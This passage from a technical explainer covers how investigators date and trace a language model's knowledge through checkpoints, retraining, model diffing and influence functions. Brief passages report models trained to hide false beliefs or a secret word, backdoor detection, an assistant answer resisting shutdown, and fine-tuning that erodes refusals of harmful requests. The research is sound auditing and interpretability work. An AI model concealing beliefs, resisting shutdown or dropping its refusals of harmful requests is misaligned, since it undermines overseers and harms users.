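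### Different questions give different dates

The date also depends on what the investigator asks. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could judge a proposed cure as right or wrong. All the models could judge proposed answers before they could name the right one. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to name the answer collapsed first, while the ability to judge it declined more slowly.

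A yes-or-no question therefore tends to date learning earlier and loss later than an open question. In the chancellor case, "Is Friedrich Merz the chancellor?" might place the change between steps 420,000 and 440,000, and "Who is the chancellor?" might place it between 460,000 and 480,000. Both could be correct, since the yes-or-no question comes closer to testing encoded knowledge and the open question tests accessible knowledge. The user in June asked the open question, so its result is the better guide to what A could have answered. Reversing a question also matters, since Calderon and colleagues found that models can recognise the answer to a reversed question among several options even when they can't produce it.

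A change of office-holder complicates the dating. Davidson and colleagues rewrote their training sentences so that each fact had a new answer. The models gave the new answer when asked to name it, but could still confirm the old one. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A checkpoint could thus agree both that Merz is chancellor and that Scholz is. An investigator who asked about only one of them would reach a conclusion about whether the model had learned of the change that depended on which name they chose.

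When candidate answers are scored by probability, longer names tend to score lower, and researchers correct for this in different ways. The choice of correction can change the interval between checkpoints in which Merz becomes more probable than Scholz, so the investigator should choose one before looking at the results.

### Retraining from a checkpoint on altered data

Bracketing can narrow down which documents a model might have learned a fact from, but it can't show that the model learned it from them. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test this by repeating a stretch of training with some documents changed. Let M₁ and M₂ be two successive checkpoints and D the documents the model was trained on between them.

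1. Choose the target facts. To study learning, these are facts that the model got wrong at every checkpoint before M₂, got right at M₂, and still got right at the checkpoints up to a fixed later step.
2. Find the documents in D that match those facts, for instance because they mention both Paris and France.
3. Replace the matching documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length, to make an altered set D′.
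4. Load M₁ together with its optimizer state. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and its state holds running averages from earlier steps that affect the size of the next adjustments.
5. Train on D′ in the original order and at the original learning rate. The result is a counterfactual checkpoint, M₂′.
6. Train again from M₁ on the unaltered D as a control, and repeat both runs several times.

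The effect of the documents is F(M₂) − F(M₂′), where F is the share of target facts that a model gets right and F(M₂) comes from the control runs. Nadkarni and colleagues applied the procedure to the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Their first case study covered simple relations, such as which city is the capital of a country. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact changed 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the data and lowered accuracy on the target facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half suppressed the learning completely, but required changing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. When the researchers instead moved documents that mentioned both halves into an earlier batch, the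 model learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

In the second study they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, which altered at most 0.7 per cent of the tokens. The swap reduced both models' tendency to do better on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that went against it, and the effect was larger in the smaller model.

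The third study used multiple-choice questions, many from science exams, which don't reduce to a pair of names. The researchers matched documents to questions in two ways: by shared keywords and by similarity of meaning, which a separate model measured. The table gives the percentage of target questions that the models answered correctly.

| Questions | Model size | Original data | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
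|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

The simple baseline scores 25 to 28 per cent on these questions, so replacing the keyword matches removed between about a fifth and two-thirds of the models' advantage over it. The documents contributed to the learning but do not fully explain it. The models may have learned part of each fact from earlier batches, or combined several documents that do not individually state it. The matching is also crude. When GPT-5 judged a sample of the matched documents, only 10 to 61 per cent, depending on the question set and the method, contained enough information to answer the question.

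The column for the original data shows that anyone who tries to recreate A by repeating its training may get a model that knows different things. The first checkpoint had to answer every target question correctly to be chosen, but models that repeated the same training on the same data got 10 to 22 per cent of those questions wrong. They also already answered 12 to 21 per cent of the questions that the original model learned only at the next checkpoint. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to unavoidable noise from spreading the computation across many GPUs.

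A developer who restarted from step 460,000 and trained to step 470,000 on the original data would therefore get a model similar to A, but not identical to it. If seven out of ten such copies answered "Merz", a model with A's history would probably have learned of the change, but A might have been one of the exceptions. Similarly, if the copies no longer learn the fact when the reports of Merz's swearing-in are removed, but the control runs reliably do, those reports were probably the source.

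All of these experiments took place within the first 6,000 steps of training, when the models were learning fastest. It is still unknown whether documents have similar effects late in a long run. The section on following the training run covers a different approach, which estimates each document's effect from the whole run without retraining.

### Comparing two checkpoints directly

An investigator who doesn't know which facts to ask about can look for whatever changed between two versions of a model, a task called model diffing. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is easy but yields billions of numbers with no obvious meaning, so most methods compare the models' activations or output probabilities instead.

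The Activation Difference Lens, which Julian Minder and colleagues developed, averages the difference in activations over ordinary text:

δ = average over texts x of [h(later model, x) − h(earlier model, x)]

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. Researchers can translate this shift into words or use it to steer the model toward writing about what it learned.

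Methods that use only the outputs have recently done better. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, let a model continue from an opening as vague as "The" and chose each token by a score that exaggerates the difference between the two versions:

score = (1 + β) log p(later) − β log p(earlier)

With β at its default of 1, this favours tokens with a high value of p(later)²/p(earlier). Suppose the later model gives "Merz" a probability of 0.04 and the earlier one 0.004, while both give "the" 0.3. "Merz" then scores 0.4 and "the" scores 0.3, even though the later model would normally produce "the" far more often.

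Brzozowski and colleagues tested the method on four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on five separate sets of false facts. An AI grader scored the results from 1 to 5, where 4 required at least two exact details, such as a name or a number. The method averaged 4 or more in 16 of the 20 cases. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.4 and usually recovered only the general subject.

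The outputs also contained a clue to the source of the training data, a fictional expert named Dr Elena Rodriguez. She appeared in the recovered text for all five subjects, from baking to Roman concrete, because the language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her name. In four of the five sets, she appeared in 25 to 56 per cent of the documents. In the baking set, she appeared in only 0.5 per cent of the documents but 49 per cent of the recovered texts. Finding a name often in such output is therefore good evidence that it was in the training data, but doesn't reliably show how often it appeared there.

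*Diff Mining* uses a simpler method. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on ordinary web text, recorded the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most at each position, and counted which tokens appeared most often. They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model that, like the Claude Haiku 3.5 in Anthropic's auditing game, hid false beliefs about how training scores answers. The most frequent tokens, which again included "chocolate", pointed to at least a third of the model's 52 false beliefs. The method also found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens when up to two-thirds of the training data was unrelated text.

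Other methods look for individual features that one version of a model has and another lacks. A crosscoder is a network that learns a shared set of features from which it can rebuild both versions' activations. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), for example, a crosscoder reduces 1,920 activations, 960 from each version, to a few active features out of 30,720. A feature that helps rebuild only the later version's activations appears to be new. But *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many features flagged this way are concepts that both versions share. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one reason is that further training can change how a model represents a concept, and current methods can't distinguish that change from a new concept. The review adds that a feature's apparent absence from the original version does not show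 that the model lacked the information.

The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic built for single models can also describe differences between models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. For most versions, the autoencoder's description of the difference contained the word. The method did worse than the best existing ones on a harder test, which used models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned.

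These results support a limited use of diffing in the chancellor case. If B came from a small update about recent changes of government, comparing it with an earlier version would probably turn up Merz's name. If B had instead gone through months of general training, his name would be one of very many differences, and researchers have hardly tested diffing in that situation. A rise in the probability of "Merz" would also not show that B had learned something new. Kocher and colleagues suspect that further training mostly changes the emphasis on what a model can already do, so the update may only have made accessible what A had already encoded. Diffing is best for suggesting which facts to test, and the investigator still has to test the earlier checkpoint on each one.

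### Missing and mismatched checkpoints

Checkpoints are large, and developers often keep few of them. Nadkarni and colleagues had to make extra ones even for OLMo 2, so they retrained the smaller model from the beginning for 10,000 steps and saved it every 500. An investigator can also retrain a model between two distant checkpoints and save it more often, but this introduces the noise described above.

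Many developers publish or archive the weights without the optimizer state. Bracketing and diffing still work, but a restarted run begins with the wrong running averages and can drift from the original for reasons unrelated to the documents. The investigator could start every run with the same wrong averages and compare the runs with one another, but the result would describe an artificial training run, not the one that produced A.

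Post-training causes a deeper problem, because it need not form a single line. Suppose the developer copied the base model at step 460,000, turned that copy into A, and meanwhile continued training the base model towards B. The checkpoint at step 480,000 would then be a relative of A but not a later stage of it, and finding Merz there would say little about A. Developers also merge models by averaging their weights:

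weights of A = ½ (weights of branch 1 + weights of branch 2)

If one branch merged into A answers Merz and the other answers Scholz, A might answer either, and no training step produced A's weights. The investigator needs a record of which version came from which, and should test every branch that was merged into A.

The deployed version may also match no saved checkpoint because the company compressed it or made a last correction before release. Comparing logged answers with the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to them, as in a replay, can reveal the mismatch but can't recover the missing weights.

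If no earlier checkpoints exist, the surviving model may still hold some information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six similar sets of facts, one after another. A probe on the final model's activations could distinguish entities learned about early from those learned about late with about 90 per cent accuracy, including entities the probe had not been trained on. A similar probe might show whether B learned of Merz before or after facts whose place in training the developer knows. But the experiment used six separate stages, whereas a real model is trained on text about Scholz and Merz throughout.

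### Which models outsiders can test

Commercial developers rarely publish intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models doesn't cover them. Without these checkpoints, an outsider can at best ask successive releases the same question, but the releases may be months apart, and a later one may not have been trained from an earlier one.

Open models allow more, and Gottesman and colleagues list five groups of them that were released with their training data and training software: Pythia, OLMo, LLM360, SmolLM and several from NVIDIA. Of the models in the experiments above, OLMo 2 has the most complete records, with checkpoints, ordered data and optimizer states. Stella Biderman and colleagues, who built Pythia, used it in 2023 for a pronoun-swapping experiment late in training. LMEnt is the most convenient for bracketing because its 12 models have about 4,000 checkpoints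 between them, one for every 1,000 steps, and a search index that links each entity to the training steps where it is mentioned. However, its largest model has only one billion parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia.

Pythia and OLMo 2 both came out before Merz took office, so neither can be used for the chancellor example. An investigator could use them to practice on an earlier handover, such as the one from Angela Merkel to Scholz in December 2021, as long as the training data covers it. The investigator could then compare the dates from bracketing with the documents the model was trained on.

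## Influence functions: tracing an answer to training data from the final weights

Knowing that a model learned a fact between two checkpoints can still leave hundreds of millions of tokens it might have learned the fact from. If the developer kept A's weights and training data, an investigator can rank individual documents by their connection with the answer. Text search ranks them by their words alone, while influence functions also use the weights to estimate how much each document contributed to the answer.

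### Searching the training text

BM25, a search-engine formula from the 1990s, scores each document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. For the query "Olaf Scholz is chancellor of Germany", a document's score rises a lot if it contains "Scholz" and barely at all if it contains "is". *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) calls BM25 a bag-of-words method, meaning that it ignores word order, so "Merz succeeded Scholz" and "Scholz succeeded Merz" get the same score.

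OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches trillions of training tokens for the longest stretches of a model's output that occur there word for word. It then retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks these with BM25. The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase among a trillion sorted positions takes only about 40 comparisons, since each one halves the remaining list.

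Exact matching becomes unreliable when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's. Each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many programs share. Similarly, an article saying that Merz had taken the oath in the Bundestag could teach A about the change of chancellor without sharing a phrase with "The chancellor is Friedrich Merz".

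Matches can also fall outside the part of an answer that an investigator most wants to explain. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 86 per cent of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 per cent were in the decision itself. A decision is only a few words long, so it can't contain many of the matches.

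Text search doesn't use the model, so it returns the same reports of Merz's swearing-in whether or not A learned anything from them. Finding such reports shows only that A could have read them. A search that finds none is more informative. If it covered all the training data and tried several wordings, it would support the explanation that A had never read of the change.

### Deriving the influence formula

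The leave-one-out effect is a more direct measure of what a document contributed. It compares the trained model with one that the developer retrained without the document:

leave-one-out effect of z = f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Here z is the training example, θ is all the weights of the trained model, and θ₋z is the weights after retraining without z. The function f measures the behaviour under investigation, which for A's answer could be the loss on that answer, −log P("Scholz" | q). A positive effect then means that retraining without z makes "Scholz" less likely, so z supported the answer.

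Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. Influence functions, which Frank Hampel introduced in statistics in 1974 and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect from the trained weights alone. The formula uses two quantities:

- The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight increases.
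- The Hessian H is a square table with a row and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight increases, averaged over the training data. Together the entries describe how the loss curves.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *Under the Influence* roughly as follows:

1. Training finds the weights θ that minimise J, the average loss over N examples. At a minimum, the gradient of J is zero.
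2. Instead of deleting z outright, reduce its share of the average by a small amount ε, so that training minimises J − εL(z). Setting ε to 1/N would remove z completely.
3. The new minimum lies at θ + Δ, where the gradient is again zero: ∇J(θ + Δ) = ε∇L(z, θ + Δ).
4. For a small shift, the left side is about HΔ and the right side about ε∇L(z, θ). Therefore Δ ≈ εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
5. Multiply this shift by the gradient of f and set ε to 1/N:

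f(θ₋z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The estimate is large when changing the weights to lower the loss on z would also lower the loss on the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts for curvature, because removing an example moves the weights further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

### A worked example with one weight

Suppose a model is a single number θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each number z. The best value of θ is the mean, 3. The gradient for an example is θ − z and the Hessian is 1, so if f is θ itself, the estimated effect of removing an example is (θ − z)/N. Later training adds the number 31.

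| | Original model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 2, 6, 31 |
| Value | 3 | 10 |
| Gradient for the example 6 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Estimated effect of removing 6 | −3/3 = −1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Value after retraining without 6 | 1.5 | 11.33 |
| Actual effect | −1.5 | 1.33 |

The estimates differ from the actual effects because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. In this model the exact effect is (θ − z)/(N − 1), so the error would be negligible with a million examples.

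More data or a better formula wouldn't remove the change of sign, because each result is correct for its own model. The 6 raised the value of the original model, A, because it was above the average of the other examples, but it lowers the value of the later model, B. An investigator who had only B's weights and applied the result to A would wrongly conclude that the example had worked against an answer it had supported.

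Something similar could happen with text. An article from April 2025 that called Merz the likely next chancellor might have made A more likely to answer Merz. Once B has been trained on many reports that Merz is in office, the same article might make B slightly less likely to give that answer. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) predicted that influence can change sign even within one training run, confirmed this in a toy model and found related shifts in language models. This is one reason to use the methods in the next section, which follow the whole training run.

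### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 40 petabytes, and the formula also requires inverting the table. Researchers therefore approximate it, and three approximations recur in recent work:

- GradSim ignores curvature. It replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves only the similarity between the gradient of the answer and that of the training example.
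- TrackStar, which *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced, estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. It measures which directions the gradients of the training examples and queries have in common, and gives those directions less weight so that they don't dominate every score.
- EK-FAC models the curvature most closely. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables have 2 million entries in total instead of a trillion. EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction, a step that the simpler K-FAC leaves out.

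With any of them, the investigator can combine the answer's gradient with the inverse Hessian once and compare the result with the gradient of each training example. Those training gradients still require a lot of computation, so most studies search only a sample of the data.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The paper checked EK-FAC's accuracy against a reference calculation on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older, much slower method, and both were more accurate than plain gradient similarity. The paper did not use retraining as the reference because it would have taken too much computation and because other work had already shown that the influence-function formula estimates something other than the effect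 of retraining.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks have many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Researchers work around this by replacing H⁻¹ with (G + λI)⁻¹, where G is a related matrix that never has negative curvature and λ is a damping term. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the original formula performs poorly in practice.

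Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the difference between this modified formula and real retraining to five sources:

- Warm-start gap. Leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch, whereas the formula describes a change that starts from the trained weights.
- Proximity gap. Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
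- Non-convergence gap. If training stopped early, training further changes the model even when no example is missing.
- Linearisation error. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Solver error. Software can only approximate the inverse.

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the difference in neural networks, including a small language model. All five sources of the difference were small in logistic regression, a simple statistical model that meets the assumptions.

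Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula is a good estimate of another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it for a model with trained weights θˢ, one looks for the weights θ that minimise:

average of D(θ, θˢ) over the training data − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far the model's predictions on a training example have moved from those it made with θˢ. The calculation therefore makes the model slightly worse at predicting z while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

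Bae and colleagues deleted random examples one at a time from the training data of five networks that classify handwritten digits. The correlation between influence estimates and the effect of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the networks. It ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 when retraining started from the trained weights, and from 0.81 to 0.99 when the estimates were compared with the proximal Bregman response function instead. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats the damped formula as the exact influence on this function rather than an approximation of retraining.

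In the chancellor case, an influence score estimates how A would change if the developer made it slightly unlearn an article. To trace the answer's origin, we need to know what A would have answered if it had never trained on the article, which the score doesn't estimate. Bae and colleagues argue that the scores are still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. They also point out that leave-one-out retraining is flawed too, because much of the change it produces in a partly trained network comes from the extra training. Random variation between training runs, which the next section covers, makes leave-one-out retraining even less reliable.

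### Whether the top-ranked sentences contain the fact

Most earlier tests on language models assumed that certain documents had taught the model a fact, and then checked whether influence functions found them. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published an experiment that tested the assumption as well:

1. They chose facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, if at least ten sentences in the training data contained both names.
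2. They trained a model on all the data and noted which of these facts it had learned.
3. They removed the sentences that contained both names of a learned fact. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name had 30,000 or more mentions.
4. They trained a second model on the remaining data, from the same starting weights.
5. They kept the facts that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first model had probably learned these from the removed sentences.
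6. They ranked sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on a wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten contained both names.

They did this with 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and separately with 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Filtering had little effect on overall knowledge. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent with the openly licensed text and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent with Wikipedia. Only 52 facts passed step 5 with the openly licensed text, and only 261 with Wikipedia.

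For those facts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences from the openly licensed text contained both names, and at most 26 per cent of those from Wikipedia did. TrackStar did best, K-FAC came close and GradSim was weakest. These rates are far better than chance, because each search covered about five million sentences. If 100 of them contained both names, ten random picks would include one about once in 5,000 attempts. Still, most of the top-ranked sentences lacked at least one of the names, and even a sentence with both may not state the fact. For example, a report of a football match in Warsaw can mention Poland without calling Warsaw its capital.

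Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at the sentences K-FAC had ranked highest for the Wikipedia model. Of the top ten sentences, 66 per cent contained only one of the two names and 19 per cent contained both. About 22 per cent were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers suspect their scoring is the cause, because it scales every gradient to the same length and so gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. A few sentences stated the same relation for another country, or contained a phrase like "capital of" without either name.

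A top-ranked sentence that contains only one name may still have influenced the answer. Christoph and colleagues found that models can favour an answer because it is common overall, even if it never appeared with the subject in their training data. Articles that mention Scholz but not his office may therefore have made A more likely to name him. Retraining A with only the top-ranked sentences removed would show how much they affected its answer.

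The methods' success also depends on what the model learned. When the query tested phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences for the largest model trained on openly licensed text contained the relevant construction. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, whereas BM25 found the construction every time. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun fits.

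Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test whether it matters when in training the model saw an example. Reconstruction depends on this, because the scores came from the final weights of the same training run. No one knows how far the 35 and 26 per cent would fall if months of further training came between the answer and the weights being examined, as they do between A and B.

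### Why text search sometimes does better

Influence functions had also performed poorly in earlier work at finding text that supports or states a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite the original TrackStar experiments, in which BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact.

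In their own experiment, BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts. The subtraction in step 6 probably explains much of the difference. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" share every word except the country, so after the subtraction BM25 searches only for "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the right answer alone, BM25 improved substantially.

Counting sentences that contain the fact also favours methods that search for words, such as BM25. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measured something closer to influence. They trained a small model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and recorded how much the probability of its earlier output changed. With ten examples from Wikipedia, the average change was 57 per cent for those ranked highest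 by BM25, 8.9 per cent for those ranked highest by TrackStar, and 8.8 per cent for random ones. They left out TrackStar's adjustment for individual queries, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Berdoz and colleagues' method works in reverse. It trains one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then looks for the training examples on which the two copies' losses differ most. The examples it selected changed the probability by 77.7 per cent. The researchers also retrained a model of literary texts without the examples that each method ranked highest for four generated sentences. The loss on those sentences rose most when they removed the examples chosen by the reverse method. Four sentences are too few to settle which method is best, but retraining gives better evidence of origin than the extra training step, which only shows what a model can learn from a document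 now.

### How many documents an answer depends on

Even an accurate ranking may not identify a single source. Grosse and colleagues expressed a passage's influence as the change in the log-probability of an answer if the training data contained one more copy of that passage. An influence of 1 would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight answers whose scores they plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, an increase of about 10 per cent in the answer's probability. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the answer. They concluded that models learn typical answers from many passages, but they searched only a fraction of the training data and may have missed the most influential ones.

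An answer of "Scholz" probably has the same kind of history, because thousands of articles named him as chancellor. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so a small leave-one-out effect for each article doesn't mean the articles were unimportant as a group.

The kind of passage that most influences an answer can depend on the model's size. Grosse and colleagues examined an answer in which an assistant said it did not want to be shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects such as Anglican bishops. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay. If A is large, the influential documents might therefore share few words with the answer.

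Word order still mattered. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. By that pattern, "the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz" would support A's answer much more than "Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor".

Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models. They warn that their results explain how a response entered a model's repertoire rather than why the finished assistant chose it. If A named Scholz because post-training had taught it to follow a handbook, influence scores for the pretraining data would not show that.

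### Whether different methods agree

Different methods may trace the same answer to different documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents per dataset with each method.

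Gradient-based and embedding-based methods produced almost uncorrelated rankings. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, only pairs with one method based on shared words and the other on embeddings exceeded 65 per cent.

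Even two gradient-based methods, simple gradient similarity and a full influence function, produced nearly uncorrelated rankings, although one method's scores predicted the other's choices well. The prediction test fits a new rule for each query, and that rule may reverse a ranking, so the test can succeed even when the two methods would give an investigator very different lists.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could exploit this disagreement by picking whichever method supports their claim. The parties to a dispute over A's answer should therefore agree on a method before anyone sees its results. Even if two methods agree, they could both be wrong, since methods that respond to shared words can make the same mistake.

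### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Ordinary influence functions explain one particular string of words, including parts of it that the investigator doesn't care about. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a direction v in the model's activations, such as the one a probe finds. The score becomes:

influence on the concept = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

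Here a(x) denotes the activations for an input x, so v · a(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. In one case, a model gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary formula identified training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The concept version, with a direction for "evil", identified examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

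To check the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that mixed harmless examples with bad medical advice, insecure code or other faulty material. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, trained again and had another model score the retrained models for malice or sycophancy. Concept influence did better than the ordinary formula on every dataset. Training on only its highest-ranked 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole dataset.

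Concept influence had a smaller advantage on a real collection of assistant conversations. With very little of the data selected, it did slightly worse than the ordinary formula, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better once the selection exceeded 10 per cent. The best result came from measuring how strongly each example activated the direction, which took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of about 1,170. This shortcut sometimes failed completely when the training examples were on a different subject from the behaviour, as when the examples contained faulty mathematics and the behaviour was malice.

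These experiments concern broad traits rather than single facts. For a single fact, an investigator could try using a truth direction from a probe with the statement that Scholz is chancellor. But if the direction tracked how often texts make a claim, the method would trace that frequency instead of A's belief.

### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

If a set of examples caused a behaviour, removing them should weaken it. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) by fine-tuning four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 per cent of training examples predicted to encourage the behaviour most and the 2.5 per cent predicted to discourage it most. They retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, after doubling their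 weight, and after rewriting their responses but not their questions.

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those the scores predicted. But rewriting their responses so that they declined to answer made the models decline more often, and rewriting them so that they gave an answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

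They found much the same when they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are safer. The model scored 0.841 without any intervention.

| Change to the training examples | Examples that should encourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Doubled in weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
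| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the supposedly important examples did less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight lowered the score instead of raising it. Rewriting them to comply had by far the largest effect. Rewriting them to refuse improved the score slightly and improved results on some other safety tests more, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

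Deleting training examples is the relevant test of where A's answer came from. Influence functions seem to find examples on the right subject, where a different response would teach the model something different. That is useful for correcting a model, but it doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour. If the developer changed "Scholz" to "Merz" in the highest-ranked articles and the retrained model then answered "Merz", this would show that editing those articles can change the answer, but A might still have learned to say "Scholz" from thousands of others.

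## Following the training run step by step to attribute an answer

An ordinary influence function uses only the final weights, so it gives two identical copies of an article the same score even if the model read one at the start of training and the other just before the end. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that this method is poorly suited to large language models. These models often read each document only once, and developers stop training them before the weights settle, so a document's effect depends on what the model reads afterwards.

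Their example is an early document about quantum computing. It makes little difference to the final model if many later documents cover the same subject, because the model would have learned the material anyway, but it keeps its influence if few do. Similarly, the first report of Merz's swearing-in could matter a lot to a model saved soon afterwards and hardly at all to one trained on thousands more, even though the later model had forgotten nothing.

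Wang and colleagues measured this on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, which they trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, a public text collection. Documents from the very beginning of the run had a large influence on the final model. Influence was much lower for documents from the early and middle parts, then rose gradually towards the end.

Trajectory-based attribution accounts for the order in which the model was trained on its data. It uses the training trajectory, which is the run's sequence of weights, data batches and optimizer states.

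### Following one example through the run

The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the real run with an imaginary one. In the imaginary run, the developer skips one example at the step where the model read it and repeats everything else in the original order:

effect of z = L(a, θ′(T)) − L(a, θ(T))

Here z is the training example, a is the answer under investigation, L is the loss, and θ(T) and θ′(T) are the weights at the last step T of the real and imaginary runs. As before, a positive effect means z supported the answer.

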